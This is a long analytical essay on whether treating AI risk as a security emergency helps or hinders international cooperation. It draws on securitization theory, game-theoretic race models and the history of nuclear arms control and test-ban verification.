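# Does Treating AI Risk as a Security Emergency Help or Harm International Cooperation? The Evidence

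## What it means to securitize AI risk, and the two claims under test

In the study of international relations, securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. In recent years scientists, company heads and government advisers have described artificial intelligence this way. Some fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help in making biological weapons, or systems that escape human control, while others fear that a rival country will get the strongest systems first.

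Many of these dangers cross borders, so it matters how alarm affects cooperation between states. People who agree that the dangers are serious disagree about this. Some think governments will accept binding limits on AI, pay for them and let outsiders check them only if they see an emergency. Others think that treating AI as an emergency puts security agencies in charge, which leads to secrecy and arms racing.

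### The parts of a securitizing move

The idea of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Its central text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998. Older work on security mostly took threats as given and studied how a state could defend itself against them, whereas the Copenhagen School studied how something comes to count as a threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, illustrates this by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year, yet societies accept them, while governments have invoked terrorism since September 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war.

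In the book's terms, a securitizing actor, usually someone with power or authority, declares that a referent object faces a threat to its existence. The referent object is the thing with a claim to survive, most often a state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate. The actor then claims that the danger justifies exceptional measures, which normal rules and procedures would not allow. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) quotes the book's summary of such a claim: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant."

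Securitization is modeled on the speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that does something as well as describing something, such as naming a ship or making a promise. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argued that a state representative who utters the word "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the danger. This claim is only a securitizing move, or emergency framing, and becomes a securitization when the relevant audience accepts it.

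Acceptance is the least clearly defined part of the theory. Buzan and his co-authors required only that the argument gain enough resonance for someone to justify emergency measures. Later scholars, whose objections fill much of the review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*, complained that this gives researchers no way to tell when acceptance has happened. One of them proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. There is also more than one audience. Paul Roe, who studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, found that Tony Blair went to war with Parliament's formal agreement but never won the public's moral support. An agreement on AI would add foreign governments to the audiences, and a speech that persuades a legislature at home may frighten a government whose signature the treaty needs.

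The definition doesn't specify what the exceptional measures will be. They could include a secret weapons program or a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into private data centers. Wæver saw security as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred to move issues out of the emergency category, which he called desecuritization. Taureck insists that this preference is not part of the theory, which is a tool for tracing the effects of security talk. Some critics have answered that certain dangers, such as climate change, are so grave that governments should securitize them. The dispute over AI largely repeats this debate.

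### A common danger, a rival, or a risk to manage

In shared-threat framing, humanity is the referent object and the danger is common to all states. The best-known AI example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released on May 30, 2023. Its signatories agreed that "the risk of extinction from AI" should be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Chinese universities. No leader of Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort.

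In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 American texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) class the statement as a threat-based securitization of humanity as a whole. This is a little generous, because the statement names an existential threat and a referent object but proposes no measure, exceptional or otherwise. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it aimed to "open up discussion". The statement is better understood as the first half of a securitizing move that leaves others to supply the demand.

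Scholars call this kind of framing macrosecuritization. Buzan and Waever (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, recall that the Copenhagen School expected it to be rare because states easily cast one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for appeals on behalf of the whole world. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, nonetheless argued for a security policy centered on humankind and warned that a national security frame could make dangers to human survival worse. Sears later studied past attempts at macrosecuritization and blamed great-power rivalry for their failures. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are warier of the word "humanity" because powerful states can pass off their own interests as everyone's. For example, a ban on new entrants to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might protect the whole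 world, but it would also protect the lead of the countries already in front.

Rivalry framing treats a nation as the referent object, the thing to be protected, and another state as the threat. The clearest case is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members of the advisory body approved. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb, devoted to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commissioners also wanted multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating from the secretary of defense, which puts a project's orders ahead of other work. Their stated goal was American leadership,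 and the recommendation doesn't mention dangers from the technology itself. Both this text and the extinction statement draw on nuclear history, but Hendrycks pointed to the cooperation that followed the bomb, while the commissioners pointed to the project that built it.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished securitization from risk-based framing, which makes no claim of emergency. In Corry's account, a threat is a direct cause of harm that people defend themselves against, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, which they manage through precaution and regulation, usually for a long time. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the same distinction but count risk-based talk as a milder form of securitization. Corry's version is more useful for judging the effects of emergency talk because it keeps risk-based talk as a separate category for comparison.

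The standard example is a reporting rule for AI developers that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would require companies that develop advanced models or hold large computing clusters to file quarterly reports and answer the bureau's questions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such duties as normal politics, much like those of drug makers and the aviation industry. Yet the rule's legal basis was largely the Defense Production Act and its stated purpose was national security, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The commissioners' DX rating rests on the same act. A government can use emergency-era powers for routine oversight,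 so a national security label is a poor guide to what a policy does.

A policy's effects can likewise differ from its motive. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that orders AI companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that China cannot copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the order also keeps the models from terrorists, which benefits China too. They conclude that the referent object matters less than how officials describe the threat and which protective measures they adopt.

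### Two chains from the same alarm

Hobson and Corry ask whether talk of existential security will bring collective emergency measures against global dangers or erode normal politics. This is also the central question for AI, and each answer depends on a series of steps that must all hold.

On the hopeful view, a credible alarm draws the attention of heads of government, who can make bargains that technology ministries cannot. Their attention brings money and legal authority, for example to set up an agency with the staff and power to inspect AI companies. A government that can control its own developers can then promise other governments that it will, which makes binding limits possible. Because each side fears the other will cheat and the stakes look so high, both accept verification that they would refuse in ordinary times.

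Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management overall, but they give two of the better arguments for this sequence. They think that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. They also note that states gave up their biological weapons programs on national security grounds and only afterwards negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, so self-interested alarm can be a step towards a treaty. The weakest step in the sequence is from authority to limits, because a government that has gained new powers over AI may use them either to restrain its companies or to mobilize them.

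The argument that securitizing AI risk harms cooperation begins with alarm moving AI into the hands of security agencies. Wæver argued that security language evokes threat and defense and gives the state the leading role, and that officials can use it to gain control of an issue. Agencies whose work is to stay ahead of adversaries then classify what they know and develop AI for military use, leaving other states to guess what they are doing. This creates a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like preparations for attack and lead others to take their own, until everyone is less safe. Each side races, takes less care, and finds an agreement harder to sign because it no longer believes the other would keep it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that, in the extreme case, a state that expected to lose the race might strike its rival's data centers.

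The doubtful step in this argument is that agency control leads to racing. Arms control has relied on intelligence agencies, whose satellites let each side count the other's missiles. Security officials may want a limit on AI if they come to think that even they cannot control it.

The two causal chains can run at once, with one ministry negotiating while another builds. Both can also stop at the start if the audience ignores the alarm. An alarm that changes nothing would count against both the claim that it helps cooperation and the claim that it harms it.

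### A ladder of cooperation and a list of harms

"Cooperation" covers anything from a polite meeting to an inspected treaty, and a claim that alarm helps or hurts it means little until the degree is clear. Five rungs, in rising order of what a state gives up, are enough:

1. Talks: officials from different states meet about AI risk and promise nothing.
2. Declarations: states endorse a common text or make voluntary pledges.
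3. Incident channels: states keep a standing line, like a hotline, for warning one another when something goes wrong.
4. Binding limits: states accept a legal obligation to restrict what they develop or use.
5. Verified limits: states accept such an obligation along with a means of checking that the others comply.

States can skip rungs. The Biological Weapons Convention is on the fourth rung because it bans a whole class of weapons, even though it has no inspection system. Which states take part matters as much as which rung they reach. A binding treaty among allies would miss a large part of frontier AI if it left out either the United States or China, whereas talks between those two are on a low rung but include the right countries.

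The harms need equally visible signs, since "militarization" can otherwise mean any contract with an army.

| Harm | Visible sign | Cost to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Governments restrict research results, incident reports or details of models | Other states cannot judge a danger or check a promise |
| Military control | Defense ministries direct the work of leading developers | Limits would now take away something that military planners count on |
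| Racing | States or companies cut testing and safety work to finish first | Restraint becomes more expensive for whoever tries it |
| Exclusion of rivals | Governments shut a rival's scientists, companies or officials out of exchanges | The state whose agreement matters most is absent |

A single event can both help and harm international cooperation. For example, an alliance that shares safety research among its members but bars Chinese scientists deepens cooperation within the alliance while harming cooperation with China.

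### What the evidence can and cannot show

A formal model can show that racing or restraint follows from assumptions about what each side wants and knows, but it cannot show that real governments fit those assumptions. Histories of nuclear weapons and disease control trace events from alarm to outcome, though there are few such cases, and warheads and virus samples are easier to count than software. Comparing many treaties provides more cases, but leaders may use emergency language where the danger is worst and agreement hardest, which could make the framing look like the cause of the difficulty. Text analysis can establish who uses which framing and how often, but not whether an audience accepted it, which is necessary for securitization. Survey experiments come closest to isolating the effect of wording, because researchers assign different wordings at random and can attribute any difference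 in the answers to them. However, the respondents do not negotiate treaties, and an opinion that shifts after one paragraph may shift back within the week. The record on AI since 2023 covers the relevant subject and actors, but it is short, and the rivalry between the United States and China affects nearly all of it. A government that warns of a Chinese lead and also bars Chinese researchers may be doing both because of the rivalry, in which case the warning did not cause the ban.

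## Theory: when emergency framing should lead to agreement and when to racing

Writers on securitization mostly ask who takes charge of an issue once people accept it as an emergency, while writers on strategy ask what each government then expects its rival to do. Resolving the dispute over AI requires answering both questions.

### The case for less security

Wæver's advice for Cold War Europe was "less security, more politics". The communist governments of Eastern Europe treated almost all contact with the West as a danger to their survival, and so claimed the right to block it by any means. Under Willy Brandt, West Germany accepted the existing order for the time being to remove that excuse. Wæver reads the long East–West talks on human rights as bargaining over which kinds of contact an Eastern government could still call a security matter. He credits the policy with softening the regimes,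 though not with bringing them down in 1989. Even so, hostile blocs cooperated by treating fewer things as threats.

The environment was a harder test because the people sounding the alarm there wanted governments to do more. Wæver granted that the security label attracts attention and resources, but gathered several reasons against using it. Security thinking deals with hostile intent, whereas most pollution is unintended. It calls for a central state response, which the researcher Richard Moss thought inefficient for environmental problems and liable to militarize them. It also encourages people to think in terms of us and them, so they look abroad for the source of a problem and overlook their own share of it.

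These objections apply to AI unevenly. Frontier AI comes from a small number of companies with enormous data centers, so it suits central regulation better than car exhaust or farm runoff does. The danger involves hostile intent when a terrorist uses a model, but not when developers lose control of one. The us-and-them objection applies fully, since an official in Washington who sees the danger as Chinese AI has little reason to inspect American laboratories.

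The weakest part of Wæver's case is its reliance on ordinary politics to handle the issue. Binding limits on a profitable technology have to override ordinary commercial interests, which is what securitization is meant to do. Détente, the relaxation of East–West tension, also rested on nuclear deterrence, which froze the military contest while diplomats talked about other things. Governments that expect AI to upset deterrence can't rely on that stability.

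### Why the nation usually wins the argument

Buzan and Wæver observed that appeals on behalf of humanity lack a ready audience, and Wæver's earlier essay suggests why. A society cannot speak for itself, so someone has to speak in its name, and the state usually claims that role. Humanity has the same problem, but anyone who claims to speak for it lacks the backing of an army, treasury or electorate.

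Emergency framings that extend beyond a single nation do sometimes take hold. The Cold War framing linked dozens of local conflicts, and the war on terror did something similar for a while after 2001. Both involved an enemy with intentions. An AI system that might one day escape control is hard to see as an enemy until it does something frightening. Before that happens, a listener can accept that AI endangers humanity and still conclude that a responsible country should build it first.

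Hobson and Corry fear that if the appeal to humanity succeeds, national security practices will simply be extended to the whole planet, with a small elite deciding what endangers everyone. Treating distant risks as immediate threats makes this worse, because almost any activity might contribute to some future catastrophe. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", whose logic, as they read it, leads to worldwide surveillance and preemptive policing. The equivalent for AI would be giving the few states that already lead the power to monitor every large computer. This objection is more about whether an agreement would be fair than whether it is likely, but a government that expects a treaty to lock in its inferiority also has less reason to sign.

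### Superintelligence as a national prize

The best-known argument for a national framing of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to confer "a decisive military advantage" and wants the United States to reach it before China. He argues that the United States could then use part of its lead to work on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He acknowledges dangers from AI itself but treats China as the enemy.

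The problem with this plan comes after the lead is won. Officials who have accepted that losing to China would be fatal will have built an organization around winning, and a year's lead gives them no reason to think the threat has passed. To use the lead to work on safety, they would first have to stop treating the issue as an emergency, and the plan doesn't explain how. The emergency framing may also create the race it describes. If superintelligence costs as much as Aschenbrenner expects, few governments would pay for it unless they were convinced that their survival depended on it.

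Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find more gaps in the plan. It assumes that China would not start a war to stop the American project, that Beijing would then either accept Washington's terms or be defeated with acceptable losses, and that an American government would care about safety once ahead. An American monopoly might also help a dictator in the United States.

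Defenders of the national framing reply that politicians have resisted restraints on AI companies, that few of them respond to appeals on behalf of humanity, and that skeptics take security officials more seriously than scientists or campaigners. They conclude that outreach to those officials is the only workable route, despite its dangers. This forecast about American politics could be wrong, since ordinary worries about jobs or children might also produce limits. Even if it is right, advocates could tell security officials that superintelligence threatens the state whoever builds it, rather than that China is the threat.

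### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the second message. It takes two assumptions from people who favor racing and, without defending either, works out what follows. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. This would require a sudden jump in capabilities, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The other assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care above all about their own survival. International relations scholars call this view of states defensive realism.

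If both assumptions hold, racing endangers the country that races. A rival that sees its nuclear deterrent about to fail has a reason to attack data centers or chip factories first. Keeping the work secret from the rival's spies strengthens that motive, while failing to keep it secret loses the lead. A sudden jump in capabilities also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system powerful enough to defeat great powers could also destroy its makers. Even if the United States avoided these dangers and won, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which might end American democracy.

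Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so promises of restraint don't hold. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone.

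A state that puts survival first may still race. Sears had reasoned that a threat to all humankind must also be a threat to every nation. Katzke and Futerman agree, but show with an example that this may not be enough to prevent a race. In the example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China builds one, which ends either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. Leaders who count those outcomes as equally fatal will build, because building carries the lower risk. They would hold back if inspections cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

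Verification is therefore central to the argument. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could change what a state wants when its survival is at stake, but inspection can change what it expects the other side to do. They think inspection could work even if it were far from perfect, because a state that strongly prefers mutual restraint will accept some risk that the other side cheats. They also acknowledge the transparency–security trade-off, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that inspections that reveal compliance can also expose military secrets. The later *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

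### A worked example

Two states each choose whether to restrain or race. A state gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. These numbers are illustrative, and only their order and spacing matter. Let p be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain.

- Restraining is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.
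- Restraint pays if 4p ≥ 2 + p, so 3p ≥ 2 and p ≥ 2/3.

Suppose a shared-threat framing convinces the state that a hastily built system could escape its makers' control, which cuts the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 1. The expected payoff of racing is then p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ 2 − p, so the threshold falls to 0.4.

Suppose instead that a rivalry framing convinces the state that falling behind would be a disaster, which cuts the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to −4. Restraining then has an expected payoff of 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4. The state does at least as well by restraining as by racing if 8p − 4 ≥ 2 + p, so the threshold for p rises to 6/7, or about 0.86.

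| What the state believes | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Restraint pays if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Racing is dangerous to the racer | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Falling behind is a disaster | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 6/7 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 2/3 |

The threshold in every row is L/(G + L). G is what a state loses by racing when its partner restrains (the payoff when both restrain minus the payoff from racing alone), and L is what it loses by restraining when its partner races (the payoff when both race minus the payoff from restraining alone). Talk of shared danger raises G, and talk of rivalry raises L.

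In this example, the shared danger lowers only the payoff of the state that races alone, although an uncontrolled system would hurt everyone. If the danger instead took 2 points from every outcome in which anybody races, the payoffs would be 4, 1, 0 and −2, and the threshold would still be 2/5 because L would not change.

The last row of the table describes an official who has heard both that AI may escape control and that China must not get it first. With these numbers, the two messages cancel out and the official is as hard to persuade as at the start. Order also matters, because a government that believes in the military prize before it believes in the loss of control passes through the 6/7 row. Alarm about the military prize alone can therefore make a government harder to persuade than no alarm at all.

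Rivalry talk can make racing the better choice whatever the rival does, which is more serious than raising the threshold. The example so far has stressed the penalty for defeat, but President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" stresses the prize for victory. If the prize lifts the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, and restraint is at least as good only if p ≥ 2, which is impossible. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and perfect inspection would not help unless the inspected states also faced a penalty for cheating.

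Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because of the payoffs they choose. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0, which gives a threshold of only 1/9. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, gives 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 0 for restraining alone and a value between 0 and 3 for mutual racing, which keeps the threshold below 0.6. Both papers treat restraining alone as only a little worse than a general race. That is hard to reconcile with a decisive military advantage, which would leave a state that restrains alone at the winner's mercy. If that outcome is worth −10 in Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the threshold rises from 1/9 to 11/19, or about 0.58. A decisive advantage makes both racing and misplaced trust dangerous, but Katzke and Futerman count mainly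 the danger of racing.

### Three risks, and a story that may fulfill itself

Rendall and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion from uncertainty alone, without assuming that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. The first risk they identify is that the United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win and neither is guaranteed to.

The second risk is war. Rivals can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two governments may each expect to win the same conflict. Competition may also push them to automate nuclear decisions, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately attack to stop a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computing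 that looks harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. The same disbelief leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Convincing a government that superintelligence is real may therefore make it both more careful and more willing to strike.

The third risk is loss of control. A race takes time and money away from safety research and rewards whoever is least cautious. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The 10-against-20 example leads to the same choice.

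Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that China is trying to get there first, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They argue that the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, many of them in the technology industry, but that China may start racing if it comes to believe the story.

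In the worked example, this effect works by lowering p. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 0.75, which is above 2/3, so they hold back. If a belligerent speech in Washington lowers their estimate to 0.6, they will race even though their payoffs have not changed, and American officials will then say that they were right about China. A warning about a rival can thus raise the threshold at home and lower the rival's trust. It is uncertain how much the speech itself would lower the estimate, because Chinese leaders can also see the data centers that American companies are building.

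Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The case for sharing does not depend on p, because sharing is worth doing even if the other side races. But if safer methods raise the payoff of racing alone from 1 back to 3, the threshold rises from 2/5 back to 2/3, and restraint becomes harder to agree on even though racing becomes less deadly.

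### What the model leaves out

The example treats each state as a single person with one set of payoffs. Real governments include ministries whose budgets grow during a race and politicians who will face voters before any treaty takes effect. The example also leaves out Wæver's point that officials use security language to gain control of an issue, which could explain why a government keeps racing when the country as a whole would be better off stopping.

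The theory also leaves out the firms that build the systems. A company that races may keep the profits while the public bears most of the risk of war or lost control, so companies can face a prisoner's dilemma even when their governments do not. Emergency powers over developers could correct this mismatch if the government used them for restraint.

The example also treats the two states as equals. Hobson and Corry's worry about hierarchy corresponds to a treaty that freezes the leader's advantage, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 to the leader but only 3 to the state behind. For the state behind, G is then zero and the threshold is 1, so it would have to be certain of the leader's restraint to be no worse off restraining itself than racing. Shared alarm could bring both states into negotiations without making this treaty acceptable to the weaker one.

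Finally, the model assumes that both governments already know how dangerous racing is, but that is much of what they disagree about. Suppose racing alone is worth 1 if the danger is real and 5 if it is not, and let q be a government's estimate of the chance that it is real. Racing alone is then worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Even odds give 3, the figure at the start of the example. Restraint is worth at most 4, so it can be the better choice only if q is above 1/4. A government with a lower estimate will race even if inspections convince it that the other side is holding back. Shared-threat framing is useful here if it raises both governments' estimates, but a joint scientific assessment might do the same without any talk of emergency.

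## The nuclear record: crisis, secrecy and arms control

After the atomic bomb destroyed two Japanese cities in August 1945, no government needed a scientific assessment to know it was dangerous. The following years are therefore a good test of what governments do once they accept a danger as real. Within twelve months the United States offered to give up the bomb and passed a law that kept nuclear information even from Britain, its wartime partner. The first treaty to limit nuclear weapons testing came only in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

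### An offer to hand over the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of international control to the physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race, before any country had an atomic bomb. By early 1946, proposals that would once have sounded naive had official backing. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear of atomic war and partly to the end of a terrible conventional war, which had persuaded many people that ordinary politics had failed.

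The most detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. It was named after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal, but the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants did most of the work. The consultants assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a determined state from building a bomb, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. The plants would be spread across many countries so that nobody would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses that this approach relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy (*Liminal 1946*, Restricted Data, 2013).

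President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the UN. Baruch opened on June 14, 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", which *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses as an epigraph. This was a very clear shared-threat framing, but Baruch had hardened the plan's terms. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto over it, and a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

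Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a ban. His plan required every bomb to be destroyed within three months, kept the veto, and left each country to punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not have let foreign inspectors move freely around the country. American officials were also losing trust in Moscow over Poland, Germany and Iran, and by the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. A less obvious reason, but a more important one for the argument about alarm, is that few of the people in charge feared an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan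 Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb (it needed four), and many officials expected to stay ahead whatever happened. Stalin seems not to have feared the bomb's destructive power much either. Baruch's language suited a frightened public, but the two governments that had to accept his plan each thought they could cope.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer a deeper explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. States, they argue, assume they will exist indefinitely, and a warning that humanity's time may run out challenges the whole system of sovereign states. Policymakers therefore come to treat the threat as something the world can live with. This explanation fits the 1940s well, but it implies failure whatever anyone said or did, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe identify conditions that might have changed the result, such as equal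 military power on both sides or leaders far more worried about the race. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

### Secrecy becomes law

While Baruch was negotiating, Congress was deciding who would run atomic energy at home. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally allowed for some exchange of scientific information with other countries, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Then, in February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the reporters' source. Public support for military control rose, and in April a Senate committee added to the bill a formal role for the military and a new category of information called "restricted data".

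The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made nearly all information about making atomic weapons and producing or using their fuel secret from the moment it existed, until an official decided to release it. Normally, information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. Communicating atomic information with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act did list sharing as a goal, but only for industrial uses and only once "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use existed. Sharing therefore depended on the kind of agreement that the UN was failing to reach, and when the diplomats failed, the secrecy had no end date.

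The Act hurt Britain first. British scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill in 1944 that collaboration would continue after the war. Most of Congress did not know about the promise, and the Act overrode it. Britain had already restarted its own bomb project, so the Act did not create a new nuclear power, but it left the British to work out alone much that they had helped to discover. They tested a bomb in 1952, and Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) dates lasting collaboration with the United States only from 1958.

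Secrecy also damaged judgment in Washington. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within about four years. Groves's rules kept them and other doubters from arguing the point openly, and Truman believed Groves. Secrecy hurt military planning too. A plan drawn up in January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the arsenal held only about seven at the end of that year.

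Some of this secrecy would probably have existed without emergency talk. *Security Classification of Information*, a history by Arvin Quist, of the Oak Ridge nuclear complex, describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's wartime controls. But McMahon's first draft was looser, and the change followed the spy story. The alarm that tightened the law was about a rival stealing the bomb, not about what the bomb might do to everyone. The current US Code, as GovInfo publishes it, still forbids exchanging restricted data until international safeguards exist, with listed exceptions. One of the later exceptions allows sharing to verify a treaty, so Congress could make room for arms control when it wanted to.

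### Twenty inspections, or three

Fear of fallout, more than fear of war, started the campaign for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific proved nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected and showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents with commentary, describes what followed. Protests spread, and President Eisenhower complained to advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, and the United States and Britain agreed to stop theirs if talks began.

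Tests in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but underground tests were harder because their tremors look like small earthquakes. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining doubtful tremors. The scientists didn't settle who would staff the posts or who could order a visit, and diplomats negotiated over those questions for the next five years.

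The West wanted inspections partly for the access they would give to the Soviet Union, a closed country into which Eisenhower hoped to get "qualified observers." The Soviets at first wanted a veto over every visit, but in 1959 they suggested agreeing on a yearly number of visits, which would make votes unnecessary. American officials had discussed as many as 100 visits a year, but in 1960 they settled on examining a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain strength, or about 20 visits a year.

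| Date | Inspections a year sought by the United States and Britain | Offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspection in principle, no number | None |

A simple calculation shows why anyone cared about such small numbers. Suppose instruments pick up 100 suspicious tremors a year, and five are secret tests. Inspectors who choose 20 tremors at random have about a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one of the tests, while three inspections give only 14 percent. If better instruments rule out half the tremors as earthquakes, seven inspections have about a 55 percent chance of finding a test, and three have about 28 percent. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better than random selection. Seven inspections might well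 have deterred a government that had a lot to lose, and three might have too. This is partly why the two sides could never prove each other wrong.

Secrecy also harmed the science. Late in 1958 an Air Force office concluded from new American tests that earthquakes were much harder to tell from explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet delegates were furious when American negotiators presented this finding, and they were right to doubt it. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. By 1962 a Pentagon research program, Project VELA, had found fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than people had feared. That made it easier for the United States to ask for fewer inspection visits, though Soviet officials took the same results to mean that visits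 were unnecessary.

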